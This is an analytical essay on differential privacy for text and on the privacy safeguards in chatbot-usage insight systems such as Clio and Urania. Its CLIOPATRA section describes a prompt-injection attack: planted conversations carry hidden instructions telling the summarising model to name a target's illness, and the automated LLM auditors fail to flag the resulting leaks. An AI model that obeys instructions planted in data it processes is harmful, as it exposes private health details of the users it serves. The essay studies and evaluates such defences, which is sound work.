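In a table of patients, a small ε protects each person because each person supplies one row. Free text has no rows, and researchers disagree about what counts as one contribution. They have given guarantees for a character, a word, a marked passage, a block of 512 or 1,024 tokens, and a whole document. Suppose Alice writes 200 messages of 50 words each. A guarantee of ε = 10 per word can add up to 500 for one message and 100,000 for all her messages. Even a guarantee of ε = 2 per message can add up to 400. A guarantee for everything Alice wrote still doesn't cover what other people wrote about her, such as Bob's messages about her divorce.

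The units also depend on what the data holder wants to do with the text, such as rewrite a message before sharing it, let a language model work from a confidential document, or train a model on a large collection.

### Replacing each word with a noisy neighbour

Under local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before anyone else receives it, and any two possible inputs must produce each output with similar probability. This requirement is too strict for a readable message. Suppose a patient tells a doctor which of 1,000 equally likely conditions she has. The doctor's best guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 999) chance of being right. At ε = 1 that is 0.3%, and the doctor can't reach 90% unless ε is at least 9.1. If the message could have a million equally likely meanings, reaching 90% would require an ε of at least 16.

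Researchers therefore use a weaker version, metric local differential privacy, which allows a larger difference between inputs that are further apart:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = z].

Here x and x′ are two words the author might have written, z is the published word, and d is the distance between x and x′ in an embedding that places words with similar meanings close together. Suppose "asthma" is 0.5 from "bronchitis" and 6 from "mortgage". At ε = 1, a published word can be at most about 1.6 times as likely if the author wrote "asthma" as if they wrote "bronchitis", but up to 403 times as likely as if they wrote "mortgage". Readers may learn that the message is about lungs, but not which illness it mentions. The protection a given ε provides also depends on the scale of the distances, so ε = 10 can protect words to different degrees in two embeddings.

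One widely used method, known as MadLib or CMP, looks up a word's position in the embedding, adds random noise, and publishes the word nearest to the result. When ε is large, that is often the original word. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Enron email about plans for a birthday weekend. At ε = 1 per word, the opening "talked to karen" became "tabloid collingwood mules". At ε = 20, the names Karen, David and Nina and the place name Bolinas were all unchanged, and the noise mostly altered the ordinary words around them.

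### Attacks that restore the text

In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could undo the rewriting. They applied MadLib to 284 short excerpts from Wikipedia pages about past events. They then showed each model one original text with its rewritten version and asked it to restore the others. An attack succeeded if the model recovered at least one name, date, place or similar detail that the rewriting had removed.

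| Model | ε = 4 per word | ε = 8 per word | ε = 12 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 77% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 60% | 82% |

Recovering one detail is a lenient test of an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 56% of the removed details at ε = 12, 27% at ε = 8 and 1% at ε = 4. The texts also favoured the attacker, because Pang and colleagues chose pages that were probably in the models' training data. One excerpt kept the words "eurovision song" and "2014", and a model trained on articles about the contest can fill in Copenhagen and the previous winner's name.

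Memory explains only part of this, though. Pang and colleagues also trained open models on pairs of original and rewritten texts, then tested them on excerpts the models had not seen. The best model recovered at least one detail in 64% of the excerpts at ε = 12 and 45% at ε = 8. These models are all old now, and an agent with web search could look up an event that its underlying model had never encountered.

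Meisenbacher and colleagues ran a similar attack on four rewriting methods and measured whether it helped two classifiers identify a text's author. One classifier was trained on original texts and the other on texts processed the same way as the target. The table shows how often each classifier identified the right author when the rewriting method was CMP and the restoring model was GPT-4o mini.

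| Texts and budget per word | Trained on originals: noisy text | Trained on originals: restored text | Trained on processed texts: noisy text | Trained on processed texts: restored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, ε = 1 | 20% | 11% | 74% | 26% |
| Yelp reviews, ε = 20 | 56% | 52% | 84% | 77% |
| Enron emails, ε = 1 | 7% | 10% | 21% | 13% |
| Enron emails, ε = 20 | 15% | 29% | 33% | 31% |

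Without any protection, the classifier named the right author for 95% of the reviews, which came from ten people, and 38% of the emails, which came from 28. Restoration helped the classifier trained on ordinary emails, probably because restored emails look more like ordinary ones, but it hurt the classifier trained on processed reviews. An attacker who holds the noisy reviews can skip the restoration, so the 74% is the relevant figure if the data holder publishes them. A third collection, of mental health posts, shows little about authorship because the classifier scored only 24% even on the originals, no better than always naming the same author.

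Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that data holders run the restoration themselves and publish only the smoother text. This is sensible because restoration can remove information about the author but not add any. The smoother text also hides the exact number of words in the original, which word-by-word replacement reveals.

### Why the theorem survives these attacks

Restoring a noisy text with a language model does not break its differential privacy guarantee, because the restored text is post-processed output and satisfies the same inequality. Pang and colleagues conclude that differential privacy may have a vulnerability to language models, but the guarantee was already weak. At ε = 12, a published word can be up to about 163,000 times as likely under one original word as under another at distance 1.

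The guarantee for a whole message is weaker still. Suppose two 50-word messages differ in every word, with a distance of 1 between each pair of words. At ε = 10 per word, the budgets add up to 500, so one message can be up to 10^217 times as likely as the other to produce the published text. The guarantee would still hold if an attacker recovered every word. In the experiments by Meisenbacher and colleagues, whole-document budgets ranged from 7 to 6,098.

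The attacks at ε = 4 failed because the text was damaged, not because of the formal guarantee. That budget applies to each word, so over fifty words it adds up to 200, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. A stronger model might recover more from the same words without violating the guarantee.

### Adding noise to characters

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds noise to a prompt before it leaves the user's computer and relies on the remote model to repair what it can before doing the task. Each character stays the same with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 93) and otherwise becomes one of the other 93 printable characters at random. Common words should be easy to repair, while names and phone numbers should be hard.

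The table shows their results on medical records, with GPT-4o mini doing the repairs. The second column is the calculated chance that a six-letter word is left unchanged.

| ε per character | Six-letter word unchanged | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5.5 | 14% | 70% | 18% |
| 7 | 61% | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 91% |

At ε = 5.5, the model restored most of the ordinary words but few of the sensitive ones. Its summaries of the noisy prompts were also fairly close to its summaries of the originals. A second attempt raised the share of sensitive words it restored only from 18% to 19%.

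The guarantee is weakest where characters help predict one another, as in common words. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compare this to a household in which either everyone has a disease or nobody does. They welcome the weakness because common words are seldom sensitive and are necessary for the model's task.

At ε = 5.5 per character, a six-letter surname has a total budget of 33, so its protection depends on how hard the name is to guess. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that the model restored sensitive words about as often as it would have restored random strings. In their example, "Harlan" became "W_rlan" and the model guessed "Halld". But a surname isn't a random string, and an agent with a list of the hospital's patients or staff might need only the remaining letters to find the right name.

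An agent may be able to identify a patient without the name if the restored words include the patient's job, illness and family circumstances. Batan Arachchige and colleagues focus on names, addresses and similar identifiers, and don't claim to protect everything a user might consider private.

### Limiting what a passage can change in an answer

A hospital might let a language model paraphrase its case notes for other staff without revealing certain passages. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, propose a way to limit how much those passages can affect the paraphrase. Software or a person first marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and places. The system then repeats these steps for each word it writes:

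1. It runs the model on the document with all the marked words blanked out, which gives the public prediction for the next word.
2. It runs the model again with one group of marked words restored, and does this for each group.
3. It mixes each private prediction with the public one, λ · private + (1 − λ) · public, using the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of the public prediction.
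4. It averages the mixtures and draws the next word from the result.

The distance is a Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is easy to add up over many words. Suppose the hospital marks a single group, the diagnosis. The model gives "cancer" a 5% chance of being the next word without the diagnosis and a 90% chance with it. The mixture would give "cancer" about a 7% chance at the strictest limit that Thareja and colleagues tested, and about 12% at the loosest.

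The system was tested on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had already marked the personal details. The attacker knew the model and everything in the document except one group of details. It had to choose the right details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how badly the system's predictions fit the original text, so lower is better.

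| Method | Attacker's success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document, with an instruction to protect privacy | 63% | 1.03 |
| Paraphrase with the marked words removed | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 26% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 29% | 1.43 |

DP-Fusion did much better than the instruction but hardly better than deleting the marked words. GPT-4o mini judged which paraphrases kept more information, and it preferred DP-Fusion's to paraphrases of the redacted document 56% of the time at the loosest setting and 45% at the strictest. Thareja and colleagues think the advantage would grow in documents with more sensitive words, and they found a larger gap in a medical collection.

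DP-Fusion improves on earlier ways of adding noise while a model writes. One of these, DP-Prompt, produced readable text only at an ε above 100,000, at which the attacker succeeded 57% of the time.

The formal budgets for DP-Fusion ran from about 16 to 66 for a paraphrase of up to 900 tokens. At ε = 16, the bound would let an attacker's odds rise by a factor of nearly nine million, so the measured 26% is reassuring, but almost none of that reassurance comes from the theorem. The budgets are this large partly because of how ε is calculated. At the δ of one in a thousand that Thareja and colleagues chose, the formula adds 6.9 regardless of the paraphrase's length.

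DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only the marked words, and standard software missed 3.9% of the personal details in these judgments. The analysis also assumes that one group of marked words reveals nothing about another, which is doubtful when a rare surname suggests a place of birth. An agent could use any unmarked detail to re-identify someone, just as it could with an interview in which only the names are masked.

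### Training a model on private text

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers in many small steps. For each training text, the software calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would make the model predict that text better. If a phone number appears in only one text, that text's gradient can push the model towards memorising the number.

Private training uses two steps to limit how much any one text can change the model. It clips each text's gradient, shrinking any that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before adjusting the model. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that provides these steps and calculates the resulting privacy budget.

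Google used this library to train VaultGemma, which had a billion parameters and was the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy when it came out in September 2025. In the technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give the settings. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn at random. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute. Two things make such modest noise workable:

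- An attacker doesn't know which sequences went into which step. The full collection of 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had roughly a one in 25,000 chance of being used in any given step.
- The noise doesn't grow with the number of sequences in a step, so a large batch dilutes it.

The guarantee was ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion, which is close to one divided by the number of sequences. The usual advice is to make δ much smaller than that.

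### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the model's announcement that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

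Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit, so the bound for that document could be as weak as ε = 14. For someone whose personal blog was spread over fifty sequences, the bound could be ε = 100. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where data clearly belongs to particular users. Web pages seldom belong to one user in this way, because a person may appear in news reports, court records and friends' posts.

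Two tests of memorisation show how much the privacy unit matters. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and the model never reproduced the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* reports a similar test on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on similar data without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. One of the completions was the second half of a long random-looking code, which the model could hardly have guessed.

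Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which treats each copy separately. They also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for people's contact details, and two of the answers contained details of real people. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because they couldn't check the training data, and a common name paired with a large employer may match a real person by chance.

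### What private training costs

Private training makes models noticeably worse. The first two rows below are standard benchmark scores from Google's technical report. The other two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked what share of the claims Wikipedia supported.

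| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B (2019), not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, answering factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The most discouraging result is on science articles, where VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles and GPT-2 came out before they were written.

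Ramesh and colleagues also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts about fictional places. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. This probably overstates the problem for large companies, because the dataset was tiny and had few examples to average out the noise. But a hospital training a model on its own notes would have a dataset closer in size to this one than to Google's.

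A hospital could instead start with a public model and train it further on private notes. Ramesh and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. When the model wrote about recent AI topics, 32.9% of its claims were correct before the extra training and 37.7% after ordinary training. Differentially private training gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model apparently learned nothing new about the subject at the smaller privacy budget. Private models also tended to state falsehoods when they had not learned a fact, which would be dangerous in a clinical summary.

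### What would settle whether a useful budget exists

| Use | Unit protected | Typical ε | What an agent can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word rewriting | One word | 1–20 per word, often hundreds or thousands per document | The topic and often the author, plus any names that come through unchanged |
| Noise on a prompt's characters | One character | 4–6 per character | Most ordinary words at the upper end, and some names |
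| DP-Fusion | One group of marked words in a document | 16–66 | Anything nobody marked |
| Training from scratch (VaultGemma) | A sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 | Facts that appear in many sequences |
| Further training of a public model | A sequence of 512 tokens | 8–16 | Facts that appear in many sequences, and whatever the public model had already memorised |

The calculation about the patient's 1,000 conditions shows that a single rewritten message can't reliably convey its meaning without a privacy budget too large to hide that meaning. Better software can't change this. Metric versions of differential privacy can still hide which of several similar words the writer chose, which may be enough for someone who wants to conceal the name of a medicine but not the illness.

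The question is still open for training, because a model can learn from many people without depending on any one of them. A company that holds millions of private messages could test this by adding invented people with invented secrets. Some secrets would appear only in their owner's messages, and others would also appear in messages from five invented friends. The company would train models on samples of 100,000, one million and ten million people, with ε set at 1, 3 and 10 for everything a person wrote. It would measure how well each model performed its intended task, then give current agents full access to the models and count the secrets they extracted.

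If models at ε = 3 came close to an unprotected model only with ten million people, large technology companies would have a useful privacy budget but most hospitals would not. If agents could extract a secret that its owner's friends had discussed, protecting one writer at a time would not be enough. Covering the owner and all five friends at ε = 3 would require a budget of 0.5 per writer, and the company would then have to test whether a model trained under that limit was still worth using.

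## User conversations with AI: layered safeguards and differential privacy compared

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its users' messages without training a model on them. It may want to know how many people ask about their health or whether spammers have found a new trick, and outside researchers have similar questions. Several companies answer such questions with insight systems, which use language models to describe groups of private conversations. Of the two best-documented systems, Anthropic's combines several safeguards without a formal proof of privacy, while Google's, Urania, satisfies differential privacy.

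### How Anthropic's system groups conversations

Anthropic introduced its system in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Suppose patient 6, the bus driver, tells Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she is 54 and has dizzy spells caused by a balance disorder. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, explain what happens if her conversation is in the sample:

1. A small language model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Anthropic calls each of these a facet. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so its answer might be "the user wants advice on dizziness at work".
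2. Software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. It also has instructions to leave out private details.
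5. Another model audits each description on a scale from 1, for text that could single out a person or small group, to 5, for text that could identify nobody. A 3 means the text might narrow the search to a few thousand people. The system discards descriptions rated 1 or 2.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, the system assigned 94% to the correct category out of twenty. Tamkin and colleagues also ran the audit on 5,000 real conversations at each stage. They found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the model's answers and none of the cluster descriptions. This test covered ordinary use, with no attacker trying to defeat the safeguards.

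Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy and k-anonymity would be difficult to apply to a system that writes rich descriptions. Its minimum cluster size resembles k-anonymity, but a description of fifty conversations can still include a detail from one of them.

### How Urania limits what one conversation can change

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by giving the model that writes the descriptions only keywords chosen from noisy counts, not the conversations.

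Urania also starts by summarising each conversation and converting the summary into an embedding. It finds the cluster centres with a differentially private method and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, but keeps these assignments secret. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives the keywords with the highest noisy counts to a model that writes the cluster's description.

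Patient 6's conversation can therefore add 1 to at most five keyword counts. With a keyword budget of ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7, so her contribution is hard to detect. Hidden instructions to the model in her conversation could change only which keywords the model picked for her.

The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus the budget for choosing the keyword list if that choice uses private data. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the keyword budget counts once, however many clusters there are.

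### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the ordinary descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The totals below include ε = 1 for the cluster sizes and ε = 1 for the keyword list.

| Budget for centres | Budget for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics captured |
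|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| No noise | No noise | None | 91% |

Most of the loss comes from the clustering. The method finds fewer useful centres when the privacy budget is small, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. Even ε = 5 is a weak guarantee, because an attacker who is 1% sure that a particular conversation was in the data could become 60% sure.

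Urania's descriptions also lose detail. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, but both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would mind the missing detail more than the model did.

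Urania does much better with more data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used it on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They published about 800 clusters, such as floor plans and restaurant menus, with a total budget of at most ε = 0.04 per conversation. At that budget, a suspicion of 1% can rise to only 1.04%.

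Random sampling probably helps explain how the budget could be so small. An attacker doesn't know which conversations the company drew, and if each has a probability q of being drawn, a procedure that spends ε on the sample gives every conversation a guarantee of

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

If the company draws one conversation in a thousand and spends ε = 1, the result is about 0.002.

This study shows that Urania can describe broad uses of a very popular product under a strict guarantee, but it doesn't show how accurate the descriptions are. Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't read any conversations to check them, and they treat the results as rough rankings. Urania also processed only the text of the requests. If someone uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this", the text would reveal little about what they wanted.

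### Protecting a person instead of a conversation

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but someone with a chronic illness may have a hundred conversations about it. At ε = 0.04 per conversation, the bound for all hundred is ε = 4, which could let a suspicion rise from 1% to 36%. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that provides differential privacy for each person. The data holder fixes a list of topics in advance, using public data or other records. Software divides each record's weight among a few of these topics, adds up each person's weights, and scales them down if they exceed a set limit, so no one can change the topic totals by more than that limit. The system then adds noise to the topic totals and gives a language model only the largest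 ones to write up. A separate program rejects any draft that mentions a topic or ranking the noisy totals don't support.

The fixed list lets analysts compare one month with the next, which is hard when clusters change every time. But the system can't report a use that isn't on the list. Finding unexpected uses was one of the main reasons for building Clio, so Razeghi's method could replace only part of it. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and online reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

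### Planting conversations beside a target's

The laboratory attack that prompted Desfontaines to ask for better evidence about Clio works by getting around the minimum cluster size. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built their own copy of Clio and attacked that, not Anthropic's live service. (Kairouz works at Google and also co-wrote the Urania paper.)

A colleague who knows patient 6's age and sex and that she has dizzy spells could try to learn her diagnosis by planting conversations with Claude. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the colleague plants 49 that mention these details, worded so that the system is likely to group them with hers. They also contain hidden instructions telling the model that writes the cluster descriptions to include the illness. If her conversation joins the planted ones, the cluster has 50 members and the system publishes a description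 that names her disorder. If it doesn't, the system drops the cluster, and the colleague learns nothing but isn't misled.

Invented patients defeat k-anonymity in the same way, but planted records don't weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on 100 invented users, whose conversations stated their age, sex, symptoms and one of 47 diseases. They hid each of these conversations among 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew the list of diseases and the target's age, sex and one symptom. A language model given only those facts, and no clusters, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

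| Models running the copy of Clio | Planted conversations joined the target's | Right when the attacker always guessed | Gave an answer when allowed to abstain | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 65%, which matches the result for the abstaining attack on Qwen. An attacker who always guessed succeeded in up to 81% of cases. Neither figure is a good guide to Anthropic's own system. In the Claude row, which is a closer match, the attacker learned 17 of the 100 diseases with near certainty.

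The first safeguard, the instruction to leave out private details, often failed. With the Claude models, the small model, Claude 3 Haiku, still included the disease in 49 of its 100 answers. It dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. The target conversations were also easy to attack, because each contained all the details the attacker needed.

Larger samples made the attack much harder. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At 100,000, every answer was right, while a guess from the symptoms would have been right about half the time. Annamalai and colleagues think a system that exposes even 2% of targets with certainty has failed. That standard is reasonable for a system Anthropic called privacy-preserving without qualification, but the 2% applies only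 to people whom somebody has chosen to attack.

### Audits that missed the leaks

The automated audit should have caught these leaks, since the descriptions openly combined a person's age, sex and symptoms with a disease. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on the 163 descriptions from which their attack had extracted the right disease, pooled across the four model families. It flagged none of them and gave 58% the best possible score. Using a stronger Claude model as the auditor didn't help. Its written rationale was that the descriptions contained no names and that age and sex were common information. The auditor assessed each detail separately, but the attacker knew them in combination, which is a long-standing problem with quasi-identifiers.

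A human reviewer would probably have noticed something wrong with these descriptions, so Annamalai and colleagues tried a version in which the planted instructions made each description look like an unrelated research request. Age, sex or symptoms then appeared in at most 15% of the descriptions, instead of all of them. With the Claude models, the attacker could still answer for 25% of the targets, compared with 26% before. They didn't test this version on human reviewers.

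Similar safeguards can appear very effective in a test without an attacker. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether cluster summaries repeat identifying text word for word. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted an example conversation leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. A minimum cluster size of 25, combined with software that removed such strings, eliminated the leaks and reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

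The removal software had patterns designed to match the planted strings, so the zero result is weaker evidence than it appears. It would have missed a description like "the bus driver with the balance disorder". CanaryBench does show that quoting users is a bad idea, but Clio doesn't quote them.

Liu and colleagues' own privacy test also used a weak attacker. It tried to detect one sensitive conversation among 100 and scored 0.58 against the ordinary system and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21, where 0.5 is chance. Annamalai and colleagues later extracted diagnoses from a system similar to the ordinary one, even though the ordinary system's score might have suggested that it leaked very little.

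They also tried their attack on Urania with the list of diseases as its keywords, the worst case. When the attacker gave an answer, it was right 15–51% of the time at ε = 25 and 58–100% at ε = 50, depending on the models. It was always right against Clio in the same test. At ε = 25 the noise often put a disease nobody had mentioned at the top of the list, so the attacker couldn't trust the description. Neither budget is small enough for the bound to explain the attacker's errors. At the budget Google used for the image study, however, the theorem rules out a confident answer from any one conversation.

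### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups had designed and run their own studies with its system, which made the dispute more important. The groups were a Stanford University lab that studies language technologies, a University of Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford lab, the only group with a finished write-up by then, found that in more than half of its conversations, people handed over consequential work, which earlier research had suggested they mostly kept for themselves.

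According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), independent researchers wrote the questions, tested them on WildChat and gave them to Anthropic, which ran the studies itself. The researchers never saw the conversations being studied. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it and altered or removed 1.8–3.3% of the clusters in each study because those clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic then published what the researchers had received.

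Anthropic also hired specialists at Imperial College London to attack the clusters before publication. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They couldn't re-identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make the descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

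Specialists attacked the clusters for two weeks, which is more testing than most publishers of interviews have arranged. The result is good evidence that agents can't easily re-identify people from these clusters. A cluster description contains far less about any one person than an interview does. But the attackers worked only from the published clusters and couldn't plant conversations, so the audit didn't test the attack that Annamalai and colleagues used.

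The Imperial team's task was to break a written threat model, which lists the attackers and harms the system should withstand. It combines the EDPB's three criteria with the UK's motivated intruder and assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models available. An attack can also succeed without naming an individual. Narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people would be a serious breach, but doing the same for a cluster about swimming would be much less concerning.

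Neither a successful audit nor a small ε ensures contextual integrity. People who told Claude about a divorce may not have expected a university to study how they felt during the conversation. METR's sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and Anthropic mentions no such condition for the other two studies.

### Whether planting is practical

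In its threat model, Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but sets it aside because the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker wouldn't know the study's questions or its dates, which Anthropic publishes only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past both automated and human review.

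Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes the attack easier because outside researchers, and possibly their acquaintances, know the design of their study. An insider could guess the dates covered by a study like METR's, which needed conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model. They add that the defence now depends on how hard it is to insert many conversations, perhaps millions. They cite a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already do this routinely.

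Their reply deals with only part of the sampling problem. If Anthropic samples one conversation in a thousand, the attacker must create about 49,000 conversations to get about 49 into the sample, and must spread them over enough accounts to meet the minimum number of users. That may be feasible for a criminal group. But patient 6's conversation also has only a one in a thousand chance of being sampled, and planting more conversations doesn't change that. If the attack then works on 2% of the targets in the sample, as it did among 100,000 conversations, its overall chance of success against her is one in 50,000. Even if she had thirty such conversations, the chance would be below one in a thousand.

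Sampling therefore gives Anthropic's system a formal guarantee. A conversation that isn't sampled can't affect the output, so at a sampling rate of one in a thousand, the whole process satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001 for each conversation, even if every other safeguard fails. This guarantee is weak, because publishing the sampled conversations in full would also satisfy it. Patient 6 could be reasonably confident that her conversation wasn't sampled, but with 250,000 conversations in the sample, a flaw in the later steps could expose many people.

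The protection also shrinks when the study covers a narrower group. Anthropic can use a model to select only conversations on a particular subject, as it did before the 2024 US elections. A study of Danish-language conversations about a rare disease might include most of the conversations on that subject, and an attacker who knew about the study would need to plant only a few dozen.

Desfontaines, who wanted companies to justify doing without differential privacy, conceded in a footnote that Clio might not need it in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable internal security and drew only a sample. Desfontaines objected that the original privacy analysis relied on none of these reasons and presented the design as safe in itself. Anthropic partly answers this objection in its threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and why planting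 seems impractical. But anyone can now download the clusters from the pilot, so Desfontaines's first reason no longer applies.

Anthropic seems right that planting posed little risk to any one person in these three studies. Its argument is weaker for the larger programme it hopes to run. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, partly because staff reviewed so much by hand, and more partners would mean more people who know the questions and dates in advance.

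### Other companies' systems

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also published studies of how people use their chatbots. Annamalai and colleagues describe the studies' methods and argue that the same kind of attack could work against each of them, but they haven't tested this.

| System | How it sorts conversations | Main safeguards | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Clusters that a model describes, or fixed answers to set questions | Minimum sizes, automated audit, staff review | None beyond sampling |
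| OpenAI | Five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each | Removal of personal details, at least 100 users per published result | None |
| Microsoft (health conversations) | A model forms and names the clusters | Removal of personal details, summaries that avoid the user's own words | None |
| Google's ATLAS | Summaries that a model uses to assign categories | Removal of personal details | None |
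| Google's Urania | Private clusters described by keywords | Noise at each step that uses the conversations | ε per conversation |

Fixed labels reveal less to an attacker because no published text can repeat what a user wrote. But an attacker could still exploit the 100-user minimum by using 99 accounts to hold conversations that fit a rare label. The label would then appear in the results only if someone else's conversation also fit it, which could be enough to confirm an existing suspicion about one person.

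Adding noise would prevent this with little loss of accuracy. If OpenAI gave each of a million conversations one label and published the counts at ε = 0.1, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 14, which is small for a label with 3,000 conversations. Protecting all of a user's conversations, up to 20 per user, would require 20 times as much noise, or about 9% of that count. The relative error would be larger for rare labels, but the 100-user minimum already removes many of them.

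Anthropic could do the same for its set questions with fixed answers. It tells researchers to use these rather than the open-ended clusters to measure how common something is, because running the system twice on the same conversations produces different clusters. Exact percentages can reveal a figure that Anthropic has withheld. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must be high. Adding noise would hide that conversation. The choice is harder for the open-ended descriptions, where Urania loses most of its detail unless the company has a great deal of data.

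### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic could test the attack on its real system by inviting independent attackers to try it. It would first create accounts for several hundred invented users, each with an invented secret, and have them talk to Claude as ordinary people do. The attackers would then plant 1,000, 100,000 or a million conversations. Some would know only what Anthropic publishes, and others would also know a study's questions and dates, as a dishonest research partner would.

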